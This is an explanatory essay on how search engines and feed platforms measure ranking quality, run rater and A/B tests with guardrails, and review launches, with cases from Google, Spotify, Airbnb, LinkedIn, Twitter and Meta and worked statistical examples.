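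Oard prepared this expert exhibit for the government in its lawsuit against Google. The government wanted to show that Google's lead depended on its huge supply of user data, and Google's expert, Edward Fox, had used IS to argue that it did not. When Fox retrained six components with about as much user data as Bing has, IS fell by 0.113 points, which was too small to distinguish from zero and equal to 2.9% of the gap between the two search engines. Oard therefore had an interest in making IS look unreliable. But his table of what Google trains on came from Fox's courtroom slides, so only the conclusion he drew from it is open to dispute.

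Google's lawyers defended the measurement as a whole. Under cross-examination in the US District Court for the District of Columbia, Oard agreed that rater experiments are valuable and said he had no preconceived view on whether a live experiment would show a larger or smaller gap between Google and Bing. That is in tension with his claim that the ratings inflate the gap. In its *Defendant's Responsive Proposed Findings of Fact* (2024), Google continued to rely on Fox's result and argued that raters who share one set of guidelines are better at resisting clickbait. It also quoted Oard's concession that Fox's study was "the best information we have" on what more data would do for Microsoft.

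IS is useful, as that defence shows, but training on ratings could still bias the score. Oard could not say how large the bias was. He doubted that all his corrections, including those for desktop queries and for errors in collecting Bing's results, would cut the gap in half. He suggested that Google and Bing could each measure both search engines and compare the results, but he knew of no such comparison in the evidence.

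The covert set prevents engineers from tuning the ranking to particular queries, but its raters follow the same guidelines as the raters whose scores Google uses for training. If both groups overrate long, formal pages, for instance, the software can learn to favour such pages and will then score well even on queries that weren't used in training.

Google tells the public that ratings "don't directly impact" how a page appears in search. This is consistent with Oard's table, because a bad rating does not push down the page that received it. But together, the ratings help set the parameters Google uses to rank every page.

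A metric can also wear out even if nobody games it, because the selection effect behind Goodhart's law gets stronger as a product matures. If a change's effects on real quality and on whatever raters wrongly reward are independent and follow bell curves centred on zero, the share of a measured gain that we should expect to be real is:

σ_q² / (σ_q² + σ_b²)

Here σ_q and σ_b measure how widely the two effects vary from one proposal to the next. Early on, when engineers still have big improvements to find, σ_q might be twice σ_b, and 80% of a typical measured gain is real. Once they have made those improvements, σ_q may fall to half of σ_b, and only 20% is real. The real share falls in this example because the remaining improvements are smaller, even though the raters are no worse than before.

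Google warns its engineers about this in a 2021 document from Oard's exhibit, which calls IS4 "an approximation of user utility" and tells staff to treat it that way. Oard said such warnings appear throughout Google's orientation slides because new graduates arrive from university in the habit of trying to raise scores. Google can also revise the metric, as it did when it replaced IS3 with IS4. But the two score results in similar ways, so any errors they share would have survived the change.

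### When two metrics conflict

Using several metrics makes a shared error easier to notice, but the metrics will sometimes disagree. Nayak said that when Google improves page quality at the margin, its live experiments tend to look worse, partly because users look for the clickbait that Google has demoted. The owner of a click metric would have reason to oppose such a change even if the owner of page quality supported it. More data may not settle the argument, since both could have measured correctly.

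Google decides in advance which metric matters more. Nayak described IS as the most important measure and said that live experiments, though useful, are "not a great sort of top-line metric". If a change improves page quality but reduces clicks, the fall in clicks is therefore a reason to investigate the change, but not to reject it automatically.

The presentation on clicks also proposed dividing the work. Some engineers would concentrate on predicting what users will click, Google would boost those results, and others would then fix the problems with quality and relevance. The click team would have a goal it could measure exactly, while the need to balance several metrics would be "largely pushed downstream". This lets specialists work quickly, but the people downstream have to resolve every conflict between metrics, so they need the authority to reject changes that meet the click team's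 target.

Companies can also keep some teams from seeing a metric that might tempt them. The engineer quoted by Search Engine Roundtable wrote that the firewall between search and advertising was so strict that he never learned how his own experiments had affected ad revenue. Under such a rule, the extra revenue from Bing's bug could not have led a search team to mistake it for a success. But he described only what he was allowed to see, and did not mention who compared the search metrics with ad revenue. Someone with access to both still has to choose between them when a change helps one and hurts the other.

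A company can make that choice more consistent by agreeing on an exchange rate. Suppose a change raises revenue by 1% and lowers IS by 0.1 points. If the company values a full IS point as much as 5% of revenue, the loss is equivalent to 0.5% of revenue and the change is acceptable. At 20% of revenue per point, the loss is equivalent to 2% and the change is not acceptable. An experiment can measure both effects but not the exchange rate, which depends on what the company wants its product to be. Neither metric owner is well placed to set the rate alone, so someone with authority over both has to set it.

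At Google, a committee reviews the measures together in a standard report before a launch. Oard, who had read many of these reports, said such decisions should rest on judgement because the same number can be good or bad depending on the purpose of the change. Clicks should fall when Google starts to answer a question directly on the results page, so reviewers can count that fall as a success. The same fall would suggest failure if the change was meant to surface better web pages.

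## Testing a proposed change

Engineers measure how a change affects the metrics before reviewers weigh those effects. Companies usually test changes on old data first and try only the promising ones on users. *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025) describes this process as a funnel. Live experiments come last because they take weeks, need millions of users to detect small effects, and may give those users a worse product in the meantime.

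Google publishes yearly counts of its search tests. According to *Improving Search with rigorous testing*, in 2023 it ran 719,326 search quality tests with raters, 124,942 side-by-side comparisons and 16,871 live experiments, and launched 4,781 changes. For 2019, the company's search liaison reported 383,605 quality tests and more than 17,000 live experiments (Sullivan, 2020, *How insights from people around the world make Google Search better*). Google nearly doubled its quality tests in four years but ran about the same number of live experiments. These counts don't show what share of ideas succeed, because one change can go through many tests.

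### Replaying old data

Feed engineers usually begin with offline scoring. They run the new model on logs of what users saw and did, and check how well it predicts the recorded actions. A common measure is AUC, the probability that the model scores a random item the user clicked above a random item the user ignored. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gets 1.

Offline scoring is quick, cannot harm users, and helps engineers find bugs. When LinkedIn rewrote its feed ranking, engineers scored recorded sessions offline and compared the results with the live software's scores for the same sessions. The comparison exposed many bugs in the live software, according to *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026).

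The main weakness of testing on logs is that they contain reactions only to items the old system showed. If the new model recommends a post the old one didn't show, nobody knows whether the user would have liked it. *ZoRRO* (2026) describes a news recommender that beat a rival model called NRMS offline, but NRMS had the highest estimated click rate in a live test with the same publisher.

How engineers set up an offline test can also affect which model scores best. *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (2026) finds that differences between models' scores may come as much from the setup, such as how researchers filter the data, as from the models themselves. At LinkedIn, leaving out many of the posts that users had ignored raised the AUC but made it worse at predicting live results.

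### Asking raters

Search companies can have raters judge results that no user has seen yet. To test a change, Google draws a sample of perhaps a few hundred queries, and raters evaluate the results with and without the change. In side-by-side comparisons, they also explain their choice. The comparison can reveal problems with the page as a whole, such as five good results that all contain the same information, which raters could miss if they scored each result separately.

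Google tests a proposed change on a representative sample of the queries it affects, because almost any change helps some queries. Huffman (2008), in *Search evaluation at Google*, imagined an engineer who wants to move every page whose title starts with the letter T up three places, and who brings several queries whose results this improves.

The sample should also reflect how much the change matters for each query. Google once tested a change that made its software treat more words as synonyms. The change looked good on a plain sample of affected queries. Google then gave more weight to queries where the change made a bigger difference, so replacing the top three results counted more than swapping the ninth and tenth. This showed that the change went much too far. In Chinese, the software had started to treat "small" and "big" as synonyms.

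Larger samples help tests detect smaller changes, but human ratings are slow and expensive. Pinterest now uses a language model to rate search results in most of its A/B tests. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest* (Wang, Whitworth and colleagues, 2025) describes training the model on about 2.6 million human ratings. On a five-point scale, the model gave the same rating as people 73.7% of the time and was within one point 91.7% of the time. Using it, Pinterest could rate more queries and sample them separately by topic and popularity, which lowered the smallest change in relevance its tests could reliably detect from 1.3–1.5% to 0.25% or less.

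The model's judgements matched people's less closely in France and Germany than in the United States. Pinterest still uses human raters when it tests a change to the relevance ranking itself, to avoid possible bias. Otherwise it could have the same problem as Google, training and testing on the same judgements.

### The live test

Raters, human or not, did not type the query and do not need the answer, so Google also tests the change on real users. It turns the change on for a small share of them, usually 0.1% at first, and compares them with a control group on measures such as clicks, abandoned queries and the time before the first click. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so a difference too large to be chance is strong evidence that the change caused it.

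Users vary so much that small effects are hard to distinguish from chance. Suppose a team wants to show that a change does not lower a guardrail metric by more than a margin d. The number of users it needs in each group is about:

n = 2s²(z₁ + z₂)² / d²

Here s is the metric's standard deviation across users. z₁ depends on how often the team will accept passing a change that does harm equal to the margin d, and z₂ on how often it wants a harmless change to pass. If those rates are 5% and 80%, z₁ is 1.645 and z₂ is 0.842. If s equals the metric's mean and d is 0.1% of the mean, n is 2 × (1.645 + 0.842)² / 0.001², or about 12.4 million users per group. Halving the margin would quadruple that number.

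The service would need 12.4 billion users, more than the world's population, for a 0.1% group to contain 12.4 million people. The first stage of a live test can therefore catch large problems but usually cannot rule out small ones.

Engineers can test a change on fewer users if they subtract the part of each result that was predictable from behaviour before the test. *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (Min, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method removed 94% of the variance in an estimate of user retention at Kuaishou, a Chinese video app. Testing on about 16 times as many users would have had the same effect.

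A team also has to decide what happens when the evidence is unclear. In the example with 12.4 million users per group, a change passes the guardrail test if its measured effect is better than about −0.034%. The team could instead run a deterioration test, which blocks a change only if the data show that it does harm, which here would require a measured effect worse than about −0.066%. A measured loss of 0.05% would fail the guardrail test but pass the deterioration test.

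The choice between the guardrail test and the deterioration test matters more when the experiment is too small. With a tenth as many users, a harmless change would pass the guardrail test only about one time in five, while a change that really lowers the metric by 0.1% would pass the deterioration test about four times in five.

### Spotify's decision rule

Companies check many metrics at once, which raises the chance of at least one error. If a team runs deterioration tests on 20 independent metrics, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless change sets off at least one alarm 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). With guardrail tests, a change must pass every one, so each added test makes a harmless change more likely to fail. If a harmless change has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent guardrails, it passes all ten only 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰).

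Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, describe how Spotify deals with both problems. Its software recommends releasing a change only if:

1. at least one success metric shows a significant improvement;
2. every guardrail metric passes its test;
3. no success, guardrail or other monitored metric shows significant deterioration;
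4. no check on the quality of the experiment fails.

For example, a team trying to increase music listening might use minutes of music as its success metric and minutes of podcasts as a guardrail, so that music does not just displace podcasts. It would also monitor the share of users whose app crashes and, as a quality check, compare the sizes of the two groups. If the team planned an equal split and the groups differ by more than chance would explain, something has probably gone wrong with the assignment or the logging, and the other results are suspect.

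Spotify adjusts each type of test differently. Only one success metric has to improve, so each additional one raises the chance of a false positive, and the success metrics have to share the 5% error rate. The deterioration and quality tests also share an error rate, because any one of them can block the change. Each guardrail test can keep the full 5%, because a change has to pass all of them. For the same reason, each guardrail test needs a much higher chance of passing a harmless change.

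Adding guardrails therefore increases the number of users an experiment needs. To have an 80% chance of approving a change that has the intended benefit and does no harm, a team with one success metric and ten guardrails needs each test to have a 98.6% chance of giving the right answer, according to the paper's formula. With the same margin and variability as before, the team would need about 29 million users per group instead of 12.4 million. The correction covers the worst case, so it requires more users than necessary when metrics move together.

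The rule requires all teams to state in advance what would count as success and to meet the same standard. It does not compare the size of a gain with the size of a loss, so launch reviewers still have to do that. It also applies to one change at a time. If 50 launches a year each lowered a guardrail metric by 0.05%, all of them could pass with a 0.1% margin, and the metric would still fall by about 2.5%.

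### Averages that hide unequal effects

Most tests compare averages, which can hide large differences between users. LinkedIn's new feed ranking raised time spent by 2.1% overall, but the increase was 2.4% for daily users and only 0.8% for monthly users, and new members showed no significant change. LinkedIn found these differences by grouping members by how often they visited. A company that doesn't compare the right groups can miss them.

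Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness through Experimentation*, describe a method LinkedIn used to find gaps without choosing the groups first. They applied the Atkinson index, which economists use to measure income inequality, to metrics such as visits:

A = 1 − [(1/n) Σ xᵢ^(1−ε)]^(1/(1−ε)) / x̄

Here xᵢ is the metric for user i, x̄ is the average, and ε (which cannot be 1 in this version) sets how heavily the company penalizes inequality. The index is 0 if all users have the same value and rises as the values become less equal.

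Suppose a site has ten users who each visit once a day. One change doubles everyone's visits. Another raises four users to 4.25 visits and cuts the other six to 0.5. Both produce 20 visits a day, so an ordinary A/B test would show the same gain. The Atkinson index, which measures inequality, is 0 for the first change and 0.22 for the second when ε, the aversion to inequality, is set to 0.5. At that level of aversion, the second outcome is worth only as much as 15.6 visits shared equally.

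Saint-Jacques and colleagues suggest choosing ε by asking decision-makers how many visits they would give up for a more equal split. A company needs the same kind of exchange rate to trade search quality against revenue. Each month, LinkedIn's team calculated the index for all experiments and met the owners of those with the largest effects, which the owners often had not intended. One change that promoted a feature did no harm to the rest of the site on average but made engagement more unequal, and LinkedIn eventually cancelled it.

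The index measures how unequal engagement is, but a user who visits less may be no worse off. It also doesn't show who gains and who loses. If a change made the most active users inactive and an equal number of inactive users active, the index could stay the same.

### Effects that spill between groups

An A/B test gives a misleading result if the treated users affect the control group. When a new feature encourages people to share videos, some of the videos go to friends in the control group, who may then share more too. This narrows the gap between the groups, so the test underestimates the effect. Spillover can also exaggerate an effect. If a new ranking helps treated job seekers apply sooner, they may take jobs that people in the control group would have got, without changing the total number of hires.

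Min and colleagues measured the problem by testing the same sharing features in two ways at once. In one experiment, Kuaishou assigned users individually. In the other, it divided about 370 million users into 73,340 clusters of people who interact a lot, and gave everyone in a cluster the same version. Sharing rose by 7.8% in the first experiment and by 26.6% in the second. When users were assigned individually, about half of the shares among test and control users went to someone in the sender's own group, compared with 90% when they were assigned by cluster. The second estimate is probably much closer to the effect of a full launch, though some spillover remained.

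Clusters have a cost. People in the same cluster behave alike, so a thousand of them provide less information than a thousand unrelated users.

Feeds are also hard to test because their rankings affect the people who write posts as well as those who read them. If LinkedIn assigns readers individually, nearly every writer has some readers in each group, and the test cannot show how writers respond to the new ranking. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (Su and Yan, 2026) explains how LinkedIn groups writers with their most frequent readers. In an earlier version, about 30% of the connections still crossed between the test and control groups. Dropping the worst-affected writers removed 85% of all writers and barely reduced that figure. The new method drops writers gradually and reassigns their readers each time, which cuts this spillover to under 10%. However,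 it typically excludes the 0.1% of writers with the largest networks from the start, so it cannot directly show how they respond.

Ranking models can also affect each other through their training data. If the old and new models both learn from all users' behaviour, each benefits from what the other tried. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) calls this "symbiosis bias". Training each model only on data from its own group of users would prevent this, but Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, warn that it can be too expensive at scale.

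Zheng and Zhao, who work at the gaming platform Roblox, argue that small tests tend to favour the existing system because creators have adapted to it and most of the training data comes from it. In one case, a new thumbnail format had no significant effect in tests but a positive effect after launch, perhaps because creators redesigned their thumbnails to suit it. They give no figures for the gain and do not explain how they ruled out other causes.

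Gradual rollout offers a partial check. The company applies the change to a larger share of users at each stage, and Zheng and Zhao recommend including a stage at 50%. If the measured effect grows with the share, people or models are probably adapting to the change. Rollout also limits the damage from a bug that the first test was too small to detect. But even at 50%, creators have to do well in two ranking systems, so the company has not yet seen how they will behave when only the new one remains.

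### Habits that form slowly

Most live tests last two weeks or less, which is too short to show how habits change. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google measured such slow changes in people's responses to ads on its search pages. Google wanted to know whether people who see many poor ads learn to ignore ads altogether.

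Running a test for longer is not enough to measure the slow change in users' habits. Showing more ads also has an immediate effect on clicks, and that effect can shift with the season and other software updates by more than the habits change. The researchers therefore compared groups that were seeing the same ads but had different histories. In one design, they gave a group the new version for months and then switched that group back to the old one. Any remaining difference from the control group had to come from what users had learned.

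The drawback of the first design is that researchers have to wait until the end of the experiment for a result. In a second design, they also gave the new version to a different random set of browsers each day. On earlier days, these browsers had almost always seen the old version. Both that day's set and the long-term group saw the new version, so the difference in how often they clicked showed how far the long-term group's habits had changed by then.

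They found that users' willingness to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. It rose or fell depending on the quality of the ads people had seen or clicked. Suppose extra ads raise revenue by 5% at once but eventually make users 8% less likely to click. A short test would show a gain, but revenue would end up 3.4% lower (1.05 × 0.92 = 0.966). Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and reported that this was good for both users and the business.

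A typical study took about three months, so Google could not run one for every change. Instead, the team used the studies to build a simple model that predicts a change's long-term effect from measures of ad quality available in a short test. The model worked less well for changes to the page design. Because the tests assigned browsers, they could not show how advertisers would respond.

### Predicting long-term effects

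Google's ads could be an unusual case. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities discussed how often short tests mislead. Most thought effects rarely change direction. In a review of 200 tests at Netflix, the two-week and two-month results would have led to the same launch decision in 95% of cases.

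That is less reassuring for ranking, because the experts named changes to content quality and relevance signals as one of the main exceptions. When YouTube lowered the scores of videos it classified as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks. After three months, it had risen above that of a comparison group without the change. A company that judged the change after three weeks might have cancelled it. Sigerson and colleagues also acknowledge that systematic evidence is scarce, and that companies run long tests mostly on their most significant changes.

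The size of an effect can change over time even if its direction does not. On social media, the effect of a ranking change on the number of daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If it grows along a curve like the one Google found, a two-week test would show only a little over a quarter of the final effect. Detecting an effect that small would take about 13 times as many users as detecting the final one.

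Companies try to predict a change's long-term effects from short-term measures. The simplest method is to take the early effect on the metric they care about, perhaps multiplied by a fixed factor, and the experts said this is often hard to improve on. A more elaborate method, the surrogate index, combines several early measures into a prediction of the long-term result. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) explains that this method depends on a key assumption that once we know the early measures, knowing whether a user had the change adds nothing to the prediction. A change that slowly reduces users' trust without affecting early clicks would violate this assumption.

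The prediction can also fail once teams start trying to improve the early metric it relies on. Suppose people who are active on day 7 of a test also tend to be active on day 60. A team could raise activity on day 7 by sending a notification every seven days, but there is no reason to expect this to make users stay. This is Goodhart's law again. A company can discover the failure only if it sometimes waits to see the real outcome, and the experts agreed that it needs at least some long experiments to check its predictions.

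### Long holdouts

A holdout is a group of users whom the company keeps on an old version for months while everyone else receives new launches. Facebook has kept such a group to measure the cumulative effect of many experiments, according to *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*. A holdout can reveal losses too small for any single guardrail test to catch. It can also show that 40 launches with a measured gain of 0.1% each added up to less than 4%, because some gains were luck, faded with time or cancelled each other out.

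Companies can also test an existing part of the ranking by removing it for some users. Facebook removed several quality terms, including those against clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures and had seen about 0.4% more posts and other items. After two years, they were less active than others. A standard test would have suggested that the quality terms reduced activity.

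Holdouts require engineers to keep old software running, and some users miss out on improvements. When a holdout covers many launches, the company also cannot tell which of them caused the result. In a social network, a holdout can also interfere with new tests. *Network Experiments with Edge Treatments and Node Outcomes* (2026) considers features that affect two connected people and are turned off if either person is in the holdout. With 5% of users in the holdout, even people who have the new feature would lack it in about 5% of their connections, and the test would underestimate its effect unless analysts corrected for this.

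Users in a holdout see posts ranked by an older system, but the people who wrote those posts may have adapted to the new one. If a ranking change leads newspapers to write angrier headlines, users in the holdout will see those headlines too, so comparing them with other users will not measure the full effect of the change.

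## Reviewing and approving a launch

After testing a change, a company has to decide from the estimated effects whether to launch it. Many changes improve some metrics and worsen others, or have effects too small to measure. The company can have a committee decide, apply a fixed rule, or combine the two.

### Google's Thursday meeting

Google filmed one of its launch reviews on December 1, 2011, and published the uncut discussion the following March. Google's *Video! The search quality meeting, uncut (annotated)* (2012) explains that the search team held a "Quality Launch Review" every Thursday. Some staff met in Mountain View, California, and others joined by video from offices such as Moscow, Zurich, Seoul and Tokyo. The change under discussion improved spelling suggestions for searches of more than ten words and affected 0.1% of Google's traffic.

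Google assigns every change an analyst from outside the team that built it. The analyst studies the change's effects and gives an opinion on whether it is good for users. Engineers who have worked on a change for months know which searches it improves and may give those too much weight. The analyst has less reason to do so, but still works for Google and is not independent of the company's wider goals.

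Reviewers rely on the analyst's report, which can run to more than 25 pages. It contains results from click evaluations and side-by-side comparisons, along with individual searches that illustrate the patterns in the data. Engineers look for a software change that would improve millions of searches like these, rather than correcting each one by hand.

At the meeting, engineers with different specialities weigh relevance against spam, speed, computing cost and the effects on different languages. Even a change to spelling correction needs several of these engineers, because a wrong correction makes every later stage work on the wrong query, and a correction that helps in English may do harm in Turkish.

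Two later descriptions add other participants. According to Google's *Systems and processes designed to surface useful information*, data scientists, product managers and engineers decide whether to launch a change, which also goes through privacy and legal review. Lawyers and privacy experts can catch problems that would not appear in a quality report. For example, raters and test users would probably like results that were improved by using personal data Google has no right to use. It is unclear from Google's descriptions whether these reviewers can block a launch on their own.

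Google chose which meeting to film, and a small spelling change is easy to show in public. The video is good evidence of the procedure but weak evidence of how reviewers handle a change that brings in money but makes results slightly worse.

Google cannot give every change this much attention. It counted 4,781 launches in 2023, or about 92 a week. A single two-hour weekly meeting would have allowed 78 seconds for each, and less if it also covered the changes that reviewers turned down. Google says its most experienced engineers and data scientists review every proposed change, so most reviews must happen outside such a meeting or be much shorter than the one in the video.

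Testing removes many weak ideas before launch review. In 2023, Google ran about 150 quality tests with raters, 26 side-by-side comparisons and 3.5 live experiments per launch. Its page on search testing still showed the 2023 counts in February 2026.

### Airbnb's escalation rule

Airbnb uses software to pick out the changes that need discussion. The company runs thousands of experiments a month, according to *Guardrail metrics for A/B tests, explained*, a guide from PostHog, which sells testing software. Airbnb's teams have different goals, such as preventing fraud or raising revenue, and a team that improves its own metric may not notice that it has harmed another team's.

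InfoQ's *Airbnb* (2021) summarizes an account of the system by Tatiana Xifara, a data scientist at the company. For each protected metric, Airbnb sets an escalation threshold, t. The software then applies up to three guardrails:

| Guardrail | When Airbnb escalates the change |
|---|---|
| Impact | The metric falls by more than t |
| Power | The standard error of the estimate is too large, for example 0.8t or more |
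| Significant loss | The metric shows any statistically significant fall, however small |

The standard error measures how much an estimate typically differs from the true effect by chance. Airbnb can reserve the significant-loss guardrail for especially sensitive metrics, such as revenue.

Suppose the threshold t is 0.5% and the standard error is 0.4%, the most the power guardrail allows. A change with no real effect then has an 11% chance of breaching the impact guardrail. A change that really lowers the metric by 0.5% has a 50% chance, and one that lowers it by 1% has an 89% chance. The impact guardrail therefore reliably catches only losses well above the threshold.

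The significant-loss guardrail adds nothing in this example, because a fall would have to reach about 0.8% to be significant. In a larger experiment with a standard error of 0.1%, a fall of 0.2% would be significant, and Airbnb would then discuss a loss of revenue that the impact guardrail would not flag.

Smaller experiments take longer to reach the same precision. With a quarter as many users, the standard error doubles, so the team has to wait longer or accept a threshold twice as high. Airbnb can raise the threshold for experiments that include a smaller share of its users, so that all experiments take about the same time. As a result, a small experiment can show a larger loss without anyone outside the team discussing it.

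Airbnb's guardrails flag about 25 experiments a month. The affected teams discuss each one, and Airbnb stops about five. The counts do not show whether Airbnb judged the rest to be false alarms or accepted their losses as worth the gains.

The number of flags is surprisingly low. If 2,000 harmless experiments a month barely met the power guardrail's minimum precision, chance alone would flag more than 200 of them on a single metric. So either most of Airbnb's experiments are far more precise than that minimum, or many never go through the guardrails.

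### Who decides, and what they have to prove

Spotify relies more on automatic rules than Google does. It argues that people cannot check every result by hand when a company starts ten experiments a week on one part of its app. It reports a rollback rate of 42%, which it credits to automated guardrails that every team must use. This rate is hard to compare with Airbnb's five stopped experiments a month, which include only changes that the wider review stopped. Teams presumably abandon many others themselves.

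Spotify also wants teams to choose their guardrails before a test begins. It warns that once people have seen the results, they will find a way to explain away every loss. A committee reading a long report is especially prone to this, since the report contains many possible explanations. But some of those explanations are right, as when clicks fall because Google has answered a question directly, and a fixed rule would block such improvements. Airbnb has a sensible compromise, in which the company sets the limits in advance and people argue only about the exceptions.

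Companies also differ in what happens after a change breaches a limit. Under the decision rule that Schultzberg and colleagues describe, Spotify's software recommends against release if even one guardrail fails, however large the benefits. At Airbnb, the people affected can still decide that the benefits are worth the loss.

An automatic veto can block updates that would make a platform safer. The Integrity Institute, an organization of people who work on the safety of online platforms, told the UK regulator Ofcom that updates which reduce exposure to harmful content typically lower engagement. If engagement is a guardrail with a veto, the rule will block many of these updates without anyone comparing the harm prevented with the engagement lost. Executives who make that comparison themselves may still reject an update, as Facebook's did with some of the safety changes in its leaked research,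 but they can then be asked to defend their decision. Vetoes make most sense for limits that a company would never trade away, such as legal requirements.

A company also has to decide what to do if a test shows neither benefit nor harm. Google rejects a change unless the evidence shows an improvement for users. Airbnb's guardrails check only for harm, and the team decides whether the change is worth launching. The power guardrail prevents a change from passing merely because the experiment was too small to detect harm.

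Google's standard spares users from pointless changes, but it also favours whatever is already in the ranking. A useless old component may stay in place because nobody has to prove that it still helps. If an engineer replaces a tangled component with a simple one that ranks pages equally well, users gain nothing that a test could measure. A strict reviewer would reject the replacement, although it would make the system easier to understand. A company could avoid this by requiring engineers to show only that such clean-up work does no harm.

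### Small losses that add up

Reviewers can judge each change sensibly and still let the product get worse. Suppose 200 launches each lower user satisfaction by 0.02%. Together, they lower it by about 3.9% (1 − 0.9998²⁰⁰). Google made about 200 launches every 15 days in 2023, though there is no evidence that its launches gradually lower satisfaction in this way.

An ordinary test would not detect any one of these losses. If satisfaction varies between users as much as the metric in the earlier sample-size example, a team would need about 309 million users in each group to detect a fall of 0.02%. But a holdout could detect the combined fall of 3.9% with about 8,000 users in each group.

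Reviewers can badly underestimate the loss if they try to save effort by adding up the measured effects of everything they have approved. Suppose they use the earlier guardrail test, with 12.4 million users per group and a pass mark of −0.034%. A change that really lowers satisfaction by 0.02% passes about 63% of the time. The changes that pass have been lucky on average, and their mean measured effect is a gain of about 0.004%. After 200 such launches, the measured effects would add up to a gain of about 0.8%, when satisfaction had really fallen by 3.9%. Including the rejected changes would remove this bias, but short tests would still miss effects that build up slowly.

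Small errors do not always accumulate like this. If the true effects were as likely to be positive as negative, they would mostly cancel out, and 200 effects of about 0.02% would typically add up to only about 0.3%. A large drift needs a common cause. For instance, every team might be trying to raise clicks, and the easiest ways to do so might each annoy users slightly. Stricter reviews of single launches would do little about that, because the problem is the goal the teams share.

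### The boost for Elon Musk's posts

A launch review also fails if someone can order engineers to bypass it. In February 2023, Twitter's engineers changed the feed to promote the posts of the company's owner, Elon Musk. Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system* reconstructs what happened from interviews and internal documents.

Musk and President Joe Biden had both posted in support of the same Super Bowl team. Biden's post got nearly 29 million impressions, while Musk's got about 9.1 million before he deleted it. Musk flew back to the San Francisco Bay Area that Sunday night to demand an explanation. At 2:36 on Monday morning, his cousin James Musk asked Twitter's engineers for urgent help with "an issue with engagement across the platform". About 80 people worked on it, and Musk's deputies had told the engineers they would lose their jobs if they did not fix it.

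The feed may have had a fault. By some internal estimates, it showed Musk's posts only about half as often as it should have, given how well they performed. The engineers also considered whether his reach had fallen because so many people had blocked or muted him, in which case the feed would have been working as users wanted.

By Monday afternoon, Twitter had deployed code that multiplied the score of Musk's posts by 1,000, far more than the two- to fourfold boost for paying subscribers. It also exempted his posts from quality filters and from the rules that keep one account from flooding the feed. Some users saw a dozen or more of his posts and replies when they opened the app. After complaints, Twitter reduced the boost but did not remove it.

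The engineers had less than a day, so they could not have run a live test of the usual length. A careful review might not have helped either, because Musk had already decided what counted as success. He had fired a senior engineer the week before, after the engineer told him that his view counts were falling partly because people had lost interest in him. The firing gave other employees good reason to keep similar explanations to themselves.

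Platformer's sources were unhappy with Musk, and one accused him of manipulating the platform. But users could see the flood of posts themselves, and Musk joked about it and promised "adjustments" to the algorithm. Code that names a single account is unusually easy to recognize as favouritism. If an owner asked for a new weight that happened to suit his posts, reviewers would find it much harder to tell the request from an ordinary change.

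### Automated risk reviews at Meta

Reviews can also weaken when a company decides they take too long. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, used to have staff assess the risks of new features and algorithm changes, including risks to privacy and to minors. A product team could not release an update to billions of users until the assessors approved it. In May 2025, NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments.

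Under the new process, the product team fills in a questionnaire. In most cases an AI system responds with an "instant decision", which lists the project's risks and the requirements for dealing with them. The team can launch once it confirms that it has met the requirements. People still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but no longer by default. Product teams decide whether to ask for a human review. Meta was expanding the system in April and May 2025, according to an employee who spoke to NPR.

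Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", still used human expertise for "novel and complex issues", and audited the automated decisions. TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec* (2025) reports that the company also said it had spent more than $8 billion on its privacy programme. But the internal documents that Allyn and Bond obtained show that Meta was considering automated reviews for AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content, which few people would call low-risk areas.

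Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that the company judges them partly on how quickly they launch products and not mainly on privacy. He thought automation could streamline the reviews up to a point, but said earlier self-assessments had sometimes turned into "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". Katie Harbath, who spent a decade working on public policy at Facebook, was more favourable to automation. She said a company that wants both speed and quality needs more AI, but that people should check the AI's work.

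Krieger's objection is the more serious one for ranking changes. At Google, someone outside the team that built the change writes the report. Under Meta's new process, the team describes its own project, and the AI can respond only to the information the team provides. A questionnaire also works best for risks that someone has already thought of. Human assessors miss things too, but their job at Meta included debating how a change might have unforeseen consequences.

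Auditing can make up for some of this if Meta checks enough decisions. Suppose the AI misses a serious risk in one out of every 200 approvals. The auditors would have to check about 600 randomly chosen approvals to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such mistake. They would still have to recognize it, and they would usually find it after the launch.

The law may slow the change in some places. Since 2012, an agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission has required Meta to review products for privacy. Meta also announced internally that its Irish headquarters would remain responsible for decisions about products and user data in the European Union.

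### Ofcom's rule on safety metrics

The UK has begun to set expectations for the tests themselves. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom writes codes that recommend how online services can meet their legal duties. Ofcom's *Draft Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2025) includes a measure for companies that test changes to a recommender system on their live service. The measure applies to services with a medium or high risk of at least two of nine kinds of illegal harm, such as terrorism, hate, harassment and foreign interference. Search engines have a separate code.

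During each test, the company should count the posts that users complain about and that it then finds to be illegal. For each of those posts, it should record how many times the service displayed it and how many users saw it. The aim is to learn whether the new version would expose people in the UK to more illegal content than the current one. The test has to last long enough for complaints to come in.

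The company should also keep a log that describes each version, gives its safety metrics and records which one it chose. Employees who develop the recommender system should have easy access to the log and refer to it when they plan later changes. This could help when someone proposes a rejected idea again, since the people who know why the company rejected it may have left.

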